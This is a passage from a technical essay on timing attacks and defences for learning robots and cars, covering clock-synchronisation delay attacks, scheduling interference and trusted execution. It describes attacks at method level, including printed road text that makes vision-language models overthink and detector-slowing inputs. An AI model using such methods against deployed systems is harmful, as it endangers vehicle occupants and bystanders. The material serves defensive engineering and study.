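The left side is PTP's estimate of the offset. It is correct only if both messages take equally long, which the device can't check because it has two equations and three unknowns.

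Suppose the device's clock is 4 milliseconds ahead, each message normally takes 1 millisecond, and the device waits 1 millisecond before it replies. All times in the table are in milliseconds.

| Case | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | t₄ | Estimated offset | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Sync 10 ms late | 0 | 15 | 16 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Delay Request 10 ms late | 0 | 5 | 6 | 13 | −1 | 12 |

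A delay of 10 milliseconds in one direction shifts the estimate by 5 milliseconds. In the second row, the device sets its clock back by 9 milliseconds instead of 4 and ends up 5 behind, while in the third it ends up 5 ahead. Every message is authentic, and every recorded time matches what the clock showed.

### How large the error can be

The round trip, d₁ + d₂, equals (t₂ − t₁) + (t₄ − t₃). The offset cancels out, so the device can measure the round trip even when its clock is wrong. Since neither travel time can be negative, the error can't exceed half the round trip, which is 6 milliseconds in the two attacked rows. If the device also knows that each message takes at least 1 millisecond, the limit falls to 5 milliseconds, which is the error the attacker caused.

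Annessi, Fabini and colleagues (2018), in *Encryption is Futile*, extend this to a bound that holds between exchanges as well:

> |error| ≤ (R − m₁ − m₂) / 2 + Tρ

R is the longest round trip the device accepts, m₁ and m₂ are the shortest possible travel times, T is the longest gap between accepted exchanges, and ρ is the fastest rate at which the two clocks can drift apart. If m₁ and m₂ differ, the device first corrects its estimate for the difference. Suppose the car accepts round trips of up to 3 milliseconds, both minimum times are 1 millisecond, and it synchronises once a second with a drift of at most 10 microseconds a second. Its clock is then wrong by at most 0.51 milliseconds, and the car travels half a centimetre in that time. An attacker can still make every round trip too long to accept. The bound then grows by 0.6 milliseconds a minute, but the device can detect this growth.

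No synchronisation algorithm can remove the uncertainty caused by varying message travel times. *Probabilistic Fair Ordering of Events* (2026) cites a proof by Lundelius and Lynch that if travel times can vary by 40 microseconds, no method can guarantee that two clocks agree to better than 20 microseconds. Synchronising more often reduces the error from clock drift but not the error from varying travel times.

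### Precise or secure

Encryption protects synchronisation messages from delay no better than it protected the smart-meter commands. Annessi and colleagues ran PTP between two Linux computers through an encrypted tunnel, while a third computer between them acted as the attacker. The attacker could still identify the PTP messages because they have regular lengths and directions and come in groups of four at fixed intervals. When the attacker delayed the Sync messages by 50 milliseconds, the device's clock settled about 25 milliseconds behind, as the formula predicts. The clock jumped when this attack began, which might raise suspicion. In another test, the attacker increased the delay gradually enough to avoid a jump, and after two hours the clock was more than 7 milliseconds off.

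Padding the synchronisation messages and randomising their timing would make them harder to find, but an attacker can delay all traffic in one direction without identifying them. *Tunable Asymmetric Delay Attack in Quantum Clock Synchronization* reports the same kind of attack on a very different technology, so the weakness isn't specific to PTP.

Annessi and colleagues conclude that synchronisation over an untrusted network can be high-precision, which they define as within 10 microseconds, or secure against delay attacks, but not both. A device can measure only the sum of its clock offset and half the difference between the message delays in each direction. Measuring that difference separately would require clocks that are already synchronised.

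The argument is sound for a network whose delays nobody knows in advance, but it isn't a general law. Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, prove that a two-way exchange can be secure to within a chosen limit under three conditions:

- Both sides authenticate their messages.
- The messages take very nearly the fastest possible path.
- The reference computer knows in advance how long the round trip should take.

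An attacker who delays one message lengthens the round trip. To hide the delay, they would have to make the other message arrive early, either by forging it or by sending it over a faster path. Narula and Humphreys prove that one-way signals, such as those from positioning satellites, can't be secured this way because they have no round trip to measure.

The third condition is hard to meet on a busy network. In Narula and Humphreys' simulation of ten routers with other traffic, the round trip averaged 80 microseconds with a standard deviation of 17, so an added delay of a few microseconds would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The delay over a short cable inside a car is much more predictable. The car also doesn't need such precision, since it moves only a tenth of a millimetre in 10 microseconds. Authentication also adds delay: *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular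 Networks* (2026) cites an experiment in which doing it in software added at least 70 microseconds, which is serious for a phone network but negligible for a learner with steps of 100 milliseconds.

### Checking one path against another

If the engineer doesn't know the normal delay, a second path can help. Finkenzeller, Butowski and colleagues (2024), in *PTPsec*, send measuring messages around a loop in both directions. Path A carries the ordinary PTP messages. When the Sync message arrives over A, the device immediately returns a measuring message over path B. When the Delay Request arrives over A, the reference computer does the same. The difference between the two loop times is

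> (A out + B back) − (B out + A back) = (A out − A back) − (B out − B back)

If B is equally fast in both directions, the last bracket is zero and the result is the asymmetry on A. The device subtracts half of it from its offset estimate. If the Sync message is 10 milliseconds late and B takes 1 millisecond each way, the loops take 12 and 2 milliseconds, so the correction is 5 milliseconds. The clock and the check use the same Sync message, so an attacker can't delay it for one without delaying it for the other.

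On a testbed of two PCs with an attacking device between them, a delay of 500 microseconds shifted the clock by 250 microseconds while ordinary PTP reported no error. PTPsec measured the full 500 microseconds in fewer than five rounds of about a second each. It also tracked a delay that grew by 1.25 microseconds per second. It needs eight messages per round instead of four, plus four more for each additional path.

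In these experiments, the attacker never delayed messages on path B. An attacker who delays outgoing messages equally on A and B makes the difference between the paths zero, so the clock goes wrong without triggering an alarm. Extra paths restore detection as long as the attacker leaves at least one of them alone.

Correcting the clock is riskier than raising an alarm. With two paths, a difference of 10 milliseconds could come from a delay on either one. If the attacker delays only path B, the correction shifts a clock that was right. Finkenzeller and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the attacked path requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how many paths the attacker controls. A device that can't make this assumption could widen its uncertainty range to cover both possibilities.

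The paths must also be separate in practice. *SoK* notes that several paths are useless if they all pass through one malicious device, so two cables that meet in the same switch offer little protection against an attacker who controls that switch. Annessi and colleagues doubt that anyone can afford enough independent paths. This worry is reasonable for a power grid but less so for a car.

### Attacks inside the device

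None of these methods helps if the device's own clock is under attack, which *SoK* shows can happen in several ways. An attacker with physical access can aim a laser at a quartz crystal, which warms it and changes its frequency. Lowering a processor's voltage at the right moment can cause errors in the time calculation. An attacker with full software privileges can change the processor's speed without informing the code that converts cycles into seconds, or write to a register that virtual machines use to shift their time. *SoK* also describes how such an attacker could make the clock of each sensor in an autonomous vehicle run at a different rate. The images and scans would then fall out of sync even if the network worked perfectly.

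*Breaking Precision Time* (Soomro and Anwar, 2025) tested attacks of this kind on two small Linux computers. The attacks changed clock readings and corrections inside the Linux kernel and left the network traffic alone. In one test, the clock settled 3 microseconds off while the PTP software behaved as if it were synchronised. In another, the error grew steadily to 10 microseconds in 200 seconds. At that rate, it would take more than two days to reach 10 milliseconds, so these particular attacks wouldn't cause problems for the test car. But Soomro and Anwar chose the rates, and neither encryption nor a second path would expose an attack with a faster rate.

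A trusted execution environment can help if it has its own clock hardware. ARM's TrustZone has a secure counter and timer, although bugs in the trusted software can still expose them. Intel's SGX reaches the network through the ordinary operating system, which can delay synchronisation messages. *SoK* proposes a fixed-rate counter that every program can read and no software can change, with a separate processor to handle synchronisation. Programs could then read trustworthy time without running inside the protected environment, where they might endanger its other contents. The synchronisation processor would still receive its messages over a network, so it would also need the delay bounds.

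### A network built for guaranteed timing

Engineers can also use a network that fixes travel times by design. Time-Triggered Ethernet, which NASA's Orion capsule and Europe's Ariane 6 launcher use, sends critical messages on a schedule that engineers compute in advance. Ordinary devices share the same switches and send their traffic between the scheduled messages. In theory, nothing they send can disturb the critical messages.

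In *PCSPOOF*, Loveless, Phan and colleagues broke this isolation with one malicious ordinary device, which used electrical interference to get a forged synchronisation message through a switch. Because the message was forged, this was not a delay attack, but it made authentic messages late. The device could inject such a message every 10 to 20 seconds. Each success could make critical devices lose synchronisation for up to a second and lose about 20 messages in a row. A message due every 25 milliseconds could take 65 milliseconds to arrive. Loveless and colleagues note that a steering outage of more than 50 milliseconds can be unrecoverable in a car.

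Redundant copies of the network didn't help, because all of them relied on the same synchronisation. A formal proof that the protocol tolerates malicious ordinary devices didn't help either, because the attack exploited the switch's electronics. In a simulated mission with real flight software components, an Orion capsule missed its docking target, passed about 115 metres beneath it and drifted away.

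Each of the possible fixes has a drawback:

| Fix | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cables | cost more and are less durable than copper |
| Surge protectors or optical isolators at the switch | add weight and new points of failure |
| Authenticated synchronisation messages | need new hardware |
| Stricter checks on message format and sender | need new hardware |
| Keeping ordinary devices away from the switches that distribute the time | may be impossible in a small network |

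The attack shows that a fixed schedule isn't independent evidence that the car's clocks are right, because the schedule limits delays only while the devices agree on the time.

### An interval instead of a timestamp

Since a device can bound its clock error but not remove it, it should report the bound with every timestamp. *LeaseGuard* (2025), a paper on databases, assumes clocks that return the earliest and latest time it could be. Google's TrueTime works this way and had an average error of 4 milliseconds in 2012. The Amazon servers in *LeaseGuard*'s tests averaged less than 50 microseconds. With such clocks, a program can be sure that event A came before event B only if

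> latest(A) < earliest(B)

A learner should follow the same rule. If the intervals of two events overlap, it should not order the events or use their order to match a reward to a step.

Suppose the safety driver's takeover button has its own computer, whose clock can be off by up to 5 milliseconds, and it records a takeover at 4,097 milliseconds. The measurement that separates step 40 from step 41 is timestamped 4,100 milliseconds, with an error of up to 1 millisecond. The takeover happened between 4,092 and 4,102 and the measurement between 4,099 and 4,101, so the penalty could belong to either step. The learner should treat the reward as missing and halt learning. With steps of 100 milliseconds, about 12 percent of takeovers at random moments would be ambiguous. If both clocks were accurate to half a millisecond, the figure would be 2 percent. Identifiers avoid the problem wherever the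 software can attach them.

When pairing an image with a scan, the learner should add both clock errors to the difference between the timestamps and accept the pair only if the total is within the tolerance.

An attacker who delays synchronisation messages can still widen the intervals. If the attacker added about 100 milliseconds to the button's round trip and the button's computer accepted the delay, every takeover would be ambiguous and learning would stop.

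A less cautious learner could guess the most likely order of events. *Beyond Lamport, Towards Probabilistic Fair Ordering* (2025) compared the two approaches in a simulation with 500 computers. Guessing ordered more events correctly when they were close together in time, but its score could fall below zero when clock errors were large, while the cautious method's score never did. Guessing also required knowing the distribution of clock errors, which an attacker can change.

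*Light Cone Consistency* (2026) points out that the cautious rule also has a weakness, because it assumes that the clock's interval contains the true time and can't prove it. Soomro and Anwar's attacks violate that assumption, so the learner should take both the time and its error bound from hardware that the main operating system can't alter.

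## Deadlines under competing tasks and costly inputs

A trustworthy clock can only show that a result is late, so before the car drives, the engineer has to show that every task will finish by its deadline, even if the other tasks need the processor at the worst possible moments. Response-time analysis does this with a short calculation, but an attacker can target the numbers it uses.

### How long a task may have to wait

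Consider one processor whose scheduler always runs the waiting task with the highest priority and interrupts less urgent tasks to do so. Each task j needs at most Cⱼ of processor time per run, and at least Tⱼ passes between the moments when it becomes ready. A task with execution time C then has a worst-case response time R of

> R = C + Σⱼ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

The sum covers every higher-priority task, and the brackets mean rounding up. The term ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times task j can become ready before the task being analyzed finishes. Since R appears on both sides of the equation, the engineer starts with R = C and repeats the calculation until R stops changing or exceeds the deadline.

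Suppose a much faster version of the test car runs three tasks, each with a deadline equal to its period:

| Task | Priority | Execution time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | highest | 1 ms | 4 ms |
| Inference | middle | 2 ms | 6 ms |
| Reward computation | lowest | 2 ms | 10 ms |

For the reward task, the first round starts from R = 2 and gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Sensing can become ready twice in 5 milliseconds, so the second round gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and the third gives 6 again. The reward task therefore always finishes within 6 milliseconds, before its deadline of 10.

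Now suppose an attacker makes inference take 4 milliseconds. The bound for inference is then 4 + 2 = 6 milliseconds, so it still meets its deadline. But the reward task's calculation goes from 2 to 7 and then to 12 milliseconds, so that task is no longer guaranteed to meet its deadline. In the worst case, it has not started after 10 milliseconds. The three tasks together need about 112 percent of the processor's time, so the backlog keeps growing. A monitor that only checks whether steering commands arrive on time would not detect the overload.

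The reward task's effective margin is also less than the apparent 4 milliseconds, because the other tasks run again if its response time grows. Inference runs a second time once the response time passes 6 milliseconds, and sensing runs a third time after 8 milliseconds. As a result, the reward task can miss its deadline if inference takes more than 2.5 milliseconds. If all three tasks slow down by the same percentage, the most they can slow down without risking a missed deadline is about 11 percent.

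The bound is guaranteed only if the execution times are true maximums, tasks become ready no more often than their periods allow, no task waits for data that another task has locked, and the scheduler follows the priorities. A compromised scheduler might ignore them.

### The Butterfly Attack

A task can also cause trouble by running less often than planned. In *Butterfly Attack* (2019), Mahfouzi, Aminifar and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation. Their attack exploits the fact that a control loop can become unstable when its delay varies, even if it never misses a deadline. They define latency L as the control task's shortest response time, and jitter J as the difference between its longest and shortest response times.

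In one example, a vehicle-positioning task takes 10 milliseconds and runs every 15. A motor controller with lower priority takes 5 milliseconds and runs every 30. The controller always waits for the positioning task, so it finishes after exactly 15 milliseconds, with no jitter. The attacker blocks messages that trigger the positioning task, so it runs only every 60 milliseconds. Every second run of the controller now has the processor to itself and finishes after 5 milliseconds. The average delay falls from 15 to 10 milliseconds, but the jitter rises from 0 to 10.

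For this motor, the controller is certain to be stable if

> L + 1.13 J ≤ 15.06

The left side rises from 15 before the attack to 16.3 during it. In the simulation, the motor no longer settled at the requested speed. A simulated quadcopter also became unstable when the attacker jammed three out of four satellite-positioning messages.

In a 2023 re-examination, *Who's Afraid of Butterflies?*, Baruah, Ekberg and colleagues traced the vulnerability to the use of the periodic task model to calculate the shortest response time. That model assumes every task runs exactly on schedule, which is no longer true when an attacker blocks messages. The sporadic task model assumes only a minimum time between runs. Under this model, the other tasks may not run at all, so the controller's shortest response time is its own shortest execution time.

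With the sporadic model, the engineer gets L = 5 and J = 10 for the motor at the design stage. The design fails the stability test, and the engineer has to change it before the motor ever runs. If a design passes, no manipulation of the other tasks within the model can push the controller outside its stable range. This is the clearest case of a correct timing guarantee defeating a published attack, but it holds only under certain conditions:

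- The attacker can make other tasks run less often or finish sooner, but can't make any task exceed its maximum execution time or run more often than the analysis allows.
- The attacker can't alter the controller or the scheduler.
- The tasks share one processor and have fixed priorities.
- The controller is stable over the whole range of delays that the sporadic model permits.

The last condition means that some designs that passed the old test will fail the new one. Baruah and colleagues suggest three ways to recover some of this loss. The engineer can treat tasks that the attacker can't reach as strictly periodic, or give unprotected tasks lower priorities where their deadlines allow it. The engineer can also design the controller for a delay in the middle of the range, so that its commands arrive up to 5 milliseconds early or late instead of up to 10 milliseconds late. Another remedy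 is logical execution time. If the software always holds the motor command until 15 milliseconds after the controller becomes ready, the jitter is zero whatever the positioning task does.

The attack may be hard to carry out. Baruah and colleagues tried to reproduce it on a small ground vehicle and a drone, both running the open-source ArduPilot software. On the ground vehicle, jamming messages raised the average error in sideways acceleration by 6.3 percent, and the vehicle stayed on course. On the drone, the positioning task took about 57 microseconds every 20 milliseconds, while the simulation had assumed 4 milliseconds every 5. Stopping the drone's task would therefore free only about 0.3 percent of the processor's time. These tests don't rule out the attack on a computer with heavier tasks, but Baruah and colleagues knew of no existing car that combined its functions on one computer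 as the original example did.

Neither study applies this defence to a learning agent, and doing so would also be harder. The stability test requires a mathematical model of the machine and its controller, and it would have to be repeated each time training changed the policy.

### Chains of callbacks in ROS 2

The response-time formula also assumes that an urgent task can start as soon as it is ready. The default ROS 2 executor breaks this assumption because it processes callbacks in batches. Computing a reward usually takes several callbacks in a row, for example to find the lane, score the car's position and pass the score to the learner.

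Sobhani, Choi and Kim (2024), in *Timing Analysis and Priority-driven Enhancements of ROS 2 Multi-threaded Executors*, build on an earlier result that a single-threaded executor runs at most one callback of any given chain per batch, apart from timer callbacks. Suppose the reward chain has four callbacks and a batch can last 20 milliseconds. If the first callback becomes ready just after the executor has collected a batch, the chain may need five batches, or 100 milliseconds, even if its own callbacks take only a few milliseconds. An attacker who lengthens any callback in those batches increases the chain's delay.

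With several threads, the executor can run callbacks in parallel, but it is harder to predict which thread will run which callback and when. Sobhani and colleagues derive bounds on response times for this case and modify the executor so that it strictly follows the priority of each chain. On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a common robot computer, the modified executor shortened the response times of critical chains and lowered their provable bounds.

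The analysis also covers reservations, which guarantee a thread a certain amount of processor time in every period. A reservation protects a thread from competing tasks, but the thread may first have to wait for its share. A thread with 5 milliseconds reserved in every 10 can initially wait up to 2 × (10 − 5) = 10 milliseconds. The wait is longest when the thread gets its share at the start of one period and at the end of the next.

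According to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), most early work covered simple chains. Real robot software branches and merges, as when a camera image feeds both the steering and the reward. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) extends classical scheduling to such graphs through a newer component, the events executor. It covers a single processor, so it doesn't deal with interference between cores.

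### A low-priority task on another core

Lower-priority tasks don't appear in the response-time formula, because on a single processor they run only when nothing more urgent is waiting. On a processor with several cores, they can run alongside urgent tasks and compete with them for caches, memory and disks. According to *LMS-AR* (2026), a memory request from one core can delay a request from another by orders of magnitude. The execution time C then depends on what the other cores are doing.

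Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this weakness in *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference*. Their attacking program has no special privileges and a lower priority than every other task. Their tool, TimeTrap, finds which delays make a robot misbehave, then creates competing work that causes them. They compared it with a plain overload attack that had a higher priority than the robot's tasks and used 80 percent of the processor's time. The table gives average results for a robot arm and for the Turtlebot3, an indoor robot on wheels.

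| Robot | Attack | Key data late by | Deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | TimeTrap, static scenes | 1.6 s | 22.1 cm | 72% |
| Arm | TimeTrap, changing scenes | 1.9 s | 25.7 cm | 86% |
| Arm | plain overload | 5.3 s | 1.78 cm | 0% |
| Turtlebot3 | TimeTrap, static scenes | 0.93 s | 13.2 cm | 61% |
| Turtlebot3 | TimeTrap, changing scenes | 0.81 s | 14.5 cm | 81% |
| Turtlebot3 | plain overload | 3.5 s | 6.3 cm | 24% |

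The plain overload caused longer delays but did less damage. On the Turtlebot3, the software detected that its sensor data was far too old and stopped the robot. TimeTrap kept its delays short enough to avoid triggering this stop. In one test, the robot planned a path through a wall using an obstacle map that was 0.76 seconds out of date. The software checked the map's age at one point in the program, but not whether the map was consistent with the robot's position.

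On the arm, the delay made ROS timers fire more than two seconds late but barely affected timers inside the operating system's kernel. Two planning threads that normally run seconds apart then ran at the same time, mixed up their data and drove the arm into a table.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested eight systems, including the self-driving software Autoware and Apollo, a humanoid robot and two drone controllers. For most of them, the real software ran on a real computer with simulated surroundings. Linux's real-time schedulers offered little protection because they share out processor time but not memory or disk access. The single-core drone controller PX4 withstood contention for these resources. But its requests for log files inherited the high priority of the code that received them, so repeated requests from the ground could make the drone leave its route or crash.

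All eight systems ran conventional robot software, so the results don't show what such delays would do to a learner. On the test car, a delay of 0.81 seconds would be about eight steps, which is the delay that ruined learning in Pong. A fail-safe that reacts only to longer delays would not protect the training data.

One defence is to limit how much memory traffic each core may cause. If a core uses up its allowance, a regulator slows it down until it receives a new one. *ETM²* (Zuepke, Pradhan et al., 2026) builds such a regulator from a debugging component that is standard in many Arm processors, and shows that it works on many boards. *LMS-AR* instead predicts each program's needs and adjusts the allowances as the programs run. This wastes less memory bandwidth, but a fixed allowance is easier to use in a worst-case calculation, because an attacker can't influence it by changing their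 program's demand. *ROSGuard* (2025) brings memory regulation to ROS 2 products that run in less controlled conditions than the most critical vehicle systems. TimeTrap also interferes with disks and networks, and limits on memory traffic don't prevent that.

### Inputs that take too long to process

Some attackers don't need to run a program on the car's computer, because an unusual scene can make the car's own software do more work. This matters most for neural networks whose computing time depends on the input. Gu and colleagues give a simple rule for when such a slowdown makes a pipeline miss its deadline. Suppose the pipeline normally takes a time T and has a deadline D, and the attacked stage makes up a fraction f of T. If the attack makes that stage A times slower, the pipeline misses its deadline only if

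> A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

If the car's pipeline normally takes 40 milliseconds, has a deadline of 100 and spends a fifth of its time on the attacked stage, that stage must take more than 8.5 times as long for the pipeline to miss its deadline. The largest figures in the literature can therefore mislead readers about the delay to the whole pipeline. SlowTrack, an attack on software that tracks objects across camera frames, made the tracking stage about 454 times slower on average but the whole camera pipeline only about 28 times slower. Groundswell raised the number of candidate objects by a factor of 188, while total processing time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

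However, the rule covers only one pipeline and assumes that nothing else changes. On a shared processor, other tasks may miss their deadlines first. In the three-task example, inference could take twice as long and still meet its deadline, but the reward task could not.

The slowdowns can be much larger in absolute terms when a robot uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. The model generates its answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time, so longer answers take longer. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) placed readable text in road images to make three models reason at length before choosing an action. In the main test, on 3,000 images, every combination of text and model produced a slowdown, by factors of 1.15 to 6.96. Unrelated text of similar length had almost no effect.

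The attack also worked with text printed on a sheet of paper about two metres from a robot's camera. It made one model 4.74 times slower and the other two about twice as slow. The robot stood still in an office, and Han and colleagues measured response times, not collisions. Even without the attack, the models were too slow to steer a car. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer when the image contained unrelated text and 47.7 seconds when it contained the attack text. Such a model could plan a route or decide whether to stop, but a faster program would have to keep the car in its lane.

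### Limits on work and on time

To keep an input from causing unlimited work, the software can set a work budget, a limit on the number of items a stage may process. Gu and colleagues explain that the limit must apply before the computationally intensive step.

An object detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates. In the worst case, it compares every pair, which means 5,050 comparisons for 101 boxes and about 180 million for 19,000. Keeping only the 300 most promising boxes before this step limits it to at most 44,850 comparisons. Keeping only ten objects after the step doesn't reduce the number, because the software has already made all the comparisons.

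This distinction affects how to interpret the independent evaluation of four latency attacks mentioned earlier. One defence that removed the surplus detections limited the detector's output to ten. It reduced the number of objects passed to the next stage from 152–300 to 6–8, but this doesn't show that the detector itself ran any faster. Limiting the length of a language model's answer does reduce the maximum work needed to produce it, because every token takes one step.

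The best evidence for limiting incoming work comes from TrackShield, a defence that restricts how many objects a tracker tries to match between frames. Under the SlowTrack attack, this restriction alone cut tracking time from 139.9 to 12.62 milliseconds per frame. With two further measures that limited suspicious tracks, tracking time fell to 6.27 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100 to 0.7 percent.

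The same tests show why one limit is not enough. With a different tracker, the attacked tracking stage took 10.94 seconds, of which 10.85 went to an earlier step that identifies objects by their appearance, which TrackShield did not limit. An attacker can also make the whole pipeline too slow while keeping every stage just below its own limit, so the engineer needs an overall time limit too. Gu and colleagues found no defence tested from the malicious input through several stages to the final effect on the system.

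A time limit on each task would make the figures in the response-time formula more dependable. In the three-task example, the scheduler could stop inference after 2.5 milliseconds and use a simpler steering rule for that step. The reward task would then keep its guarantee if the simpler rule fits into the same limit and stopping inference takes no extra time. Han and colleagues propose something similar for robots, with time and token limits and a smaller fallback model, but they don't test it. An agent can also be trained to cope with slow inference, but this doesn't help other tasks meet their deadlines.

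Limits can also damage the training data. On a crowded street, a limit on boxes may remove a real pedestrian, which would mislead the learner just as the undetected truck did in the earlier example. The software should therefore mark a step as unusable for learning whenever a stage reaches its limit. The share of unusable steps also needs a limit, as with missing rewards.

### Training on the same computer

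Training is another heavy task that competes with control. To decide how large its training batches should be, the 2023 system *R3* by Li, Samanta and colleagues compares two fractions before each training episode:

> a = time used / time allowed
>
> b = training data used / training data planned

If a is greater than b, training is behind schedule, and R3 puts more transitions in each batch. Larger batches use the graphics processor more efficiently, so training gets through the planned data sooner. If a is less than b, R3 reduces the batch size. It keeps the size between a minimum and four times that minimum, because very small or very large batches can make learning unstable.

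R3 also reduces the replay buffer's memory use. In a common setup for Atari games, each state consists of the last four images, so the buffer stores most images four times. R3 stores each image once and refers to it where needed, which can save about 75 percent of the memory. The standard Atari settings needed about 40 gigabytes, more than either of the two robot computers in the tests had.

On simple control tasks, R3 missed fewer deadlines than standard settings and cut average training time by 39.3 percent on the older robot computer and 8.2 percent on the newer one. But R3 adjusts only after training has fallen behind, so it provides no worst-case bound. It runs one training job at a time and does not schedule training against competing tasks such as steering. If an attacker slowed training, R3 would respond with larger batches, which could keep the graphics processor busy for longer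 at a stretch and delay inference. No direct successor appears to have solved these problems.

Giving training the lowest priority seems safer for a car that learns as it drives, since a late update does less harm than a late steering command. In the three-task example, sensing, inference and reward computation use 47 of every 60 milliseconds, which leaves 13 for training. If an attacker lengthens inference to 2.5 milliseconds, only 8 milliseconds remain for training, and the car would learn more than a third more slowly even though every task still meets its deadline.

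This calculation covers only the main processor. Many robots use a single graphics processor for both training and inference, and giving training a low priority on the main processor may not stop a batch already running on the graphics processor. The engineer would have to keep batches short enough that inference can wait for one to finish and still meet its deadline, or run inference on separate hardware.

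## Schedulers that resist takeover, and what a regular schedule reveals

Response-time analysis assumes that the scheduler follows its rules. An attacker who controls the operating system can invalidate the engineer's bounds by lowering a task's priority, stopping the task or slowing the processor. The attacker in the 2022 reward experiments had this kind of control over the scheduler.

Running critical tasks in a trusted execution environment usually doesn't guarantee their timing. Most such environments protect only confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data) and integrity (outsiders can't change it). Timing also needs availability, which means that the program gets to run when it has to. Habeeb and Chen (2026), in *Ringmaster*, explain how an operating system can delay a program whose memory it can't read. It can be slow to supply a page of memory, postpone its answer when the program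 asks to read a file, or end the program. Ordinary security software can make matters worse. Li, Wang and Zhang note in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that the usual response to a detected attack is to crash the program, which is dangerous if the program controls steering.

### A scheduler inside the protected part

*RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents an environment that also protects availability. It uses ARM's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal world, where Linux and most other software run, and a secure world, whose memory Linux can't access. A processor core runs only one world at a time, so the security of the timing depends on which world controls the switch between them.

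1. A small top-level scheduler in the secure world divides processor time between the two worlds. Each world then schedules its own tasks. Linux can misuse its own share but can't take more, so the engineer doesn't have to trust Linux's large and complicated scheduler.
2. A hardware timer that Linux can't switch off interrupts Linux when its share is used up and returns control to the trusted scheduler.
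3. A clock that Linux can't change measures how much time has really passed.
4. One monitor checks which devices and settings the normal world tries to access. Another limits how long an untrusted task can occupy a device, so that a critical task doesn't have to wait behind it.
5. Critical tasks reach their sensors and motors through cut-down drivers. Complete drivers contain too much code to trust, so RT-TEE records the messages that a driver sends for a routine operation, such as reading a barometer, and replays them when needed.

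The engineer still has to choose the shares carefully. If the secure world gets 10 milliseconds in every 50, the formula for reserved processor time gives a wait of up to 2 × (50 − 10) = 80 milliseconds, which is most of a step on the test car. With 2 milliseconds in every 10, the secure world gets the same fraction of the processor and the longest wait falls to 16 milliseconds, but the processor has to switch between the worlds more often.

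Wang, Li and colleagues built prototypes for two families of ARM processors. They tested a rover and a plane in simulation, and a quadcopter both in simulation and in the air. Their later paper, *Demo*, shows why a guaranteed share of time is not enough. An attacker who had taken over Linux halved the processor's frequency while a drone was working out its position. The critical tasks still got their share of time, but they could do only half as much computing in it. The drone deviated by more than 3 metres, enough to hit machinery in the factory hall. With RT-TEE, the monitor rejected the frequency change while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small. The demonstration used a simulator and recorded flight data, and the positioning software was not a learning agent.

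The same attack would overload the processor in the three-task example from the response-time analysis. Those tasks need 78 percent of the processor's time at full speed, and would need 157 percent if their execution times doubled.

### Conflicts between protection and timing

Trusted code can itself cause delays. On small microcontrollers, it often switches off interrupts so that malware can't interfere while it works. But many real-time operating systems keep time by counting regular interrupts, called ticks. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, show that the hardware remembers only one missed tick and discards the rest. If a tick comes every T milliseconds, and trusted code starts φ milliseconds after the last tick and runs for A milliseconds, the number of lost ticks is

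> max(0, ⌊(φ + A) / T⌋ − 1)

The brackets mean rounding down. With a tick every millisecond, trusted code that starts 0.4 milliseconds after a tick and runs for 4.8 milliseconds blocks five ticks, and the operating system loses four of them.

In experiments with a tick every 0.1 milliseconds, installing a software patch made the operating system's clock lose about 2.9 seconds. Checking the device's memory for tampering took 202 or 238 milliseconds, depending on the operating system, which would be more than two steps on the test car. Short security checks that ran very often also made the clock fall steadily behind.

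Joia Neto and colleagues let the secure world measure the missing time and correct the operating system before it resumes. The correction moves the clock forward, wakes the tasks that the missed ticks should have woken, and ends the timeouts they should have ended. In tests with a motor, it restored normal control. But it can't recover the lost time, so a steering task that should have run during those 2.9 seconds still didn't run. The engineer should therefore allow long security operations only when the car is parked.

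Another approach allows a task to be interrupted but makes the interruptions visible. A proof of execution is cryptographic evidence that a particular piece of code ran correctly on a device and produced a particular output. Earlier versions required the code to run without interruption, which could make other tasks miss their deadlines. In *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) let an unmodified real-time operating system interrupt the code. The proof shows where each interruption happened and how many clock cycles it lasted.

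A position sensor on the test car could attach such a proof to each measurement, and the learner could reject any measurement if the code that produced it had paused for too long. A hidden delay would then become a missing measurement, but a compromised operating system can still selectively withhold measurements by refusing to run the code.

The third conflict is practical. Habeeb and Chen found it difficult to name any deployed vehicle or robot that uses a trusted execution environment to protect availability. One reason they give is that the designs that protect timing give programs very little access to services such as files or network connections. Their system lets a protected program request these services from Linux through a queue in shared memory and continue without waiting for a reply. If Linux never replies, the program still has its own processor time and its own drivers for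 critical devices.

Habeeb and Chen tested the design on a drone whose protected controller used Linux to communicate with the ground. If Linux cuts the connection, the controller can still stabilise and direct the drone. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small single-board computer, protected programs moved data at most 3 percent more slowly than ordinary ones. They leave competition for caches and memory to other defences, so the competing-task attacks described earlier could still slow the controller.

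Their formal model suggests a rule for a car with a learned policy. The policy could run in Linux, while a protected controller has to send a valid command within a fixed time. The controller needs at most half of that time to check and send a command. If Linux supplies a valid command in the first half, the controller uses it. Otherwise it sends its own backup command. With steps of 100 milliseconds, the policy would have 50 milliseconds to produce a command.

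### Which parts of a learner to isolate

The smallest useful design for the test car puts sensor capture, step labelling and a safety controller in the secure world. This prevents Linux from forging an identifier or a timestamp, and lets the car brake even if the policy doesn't respond. Inference, reward computation and training stay in Linux.

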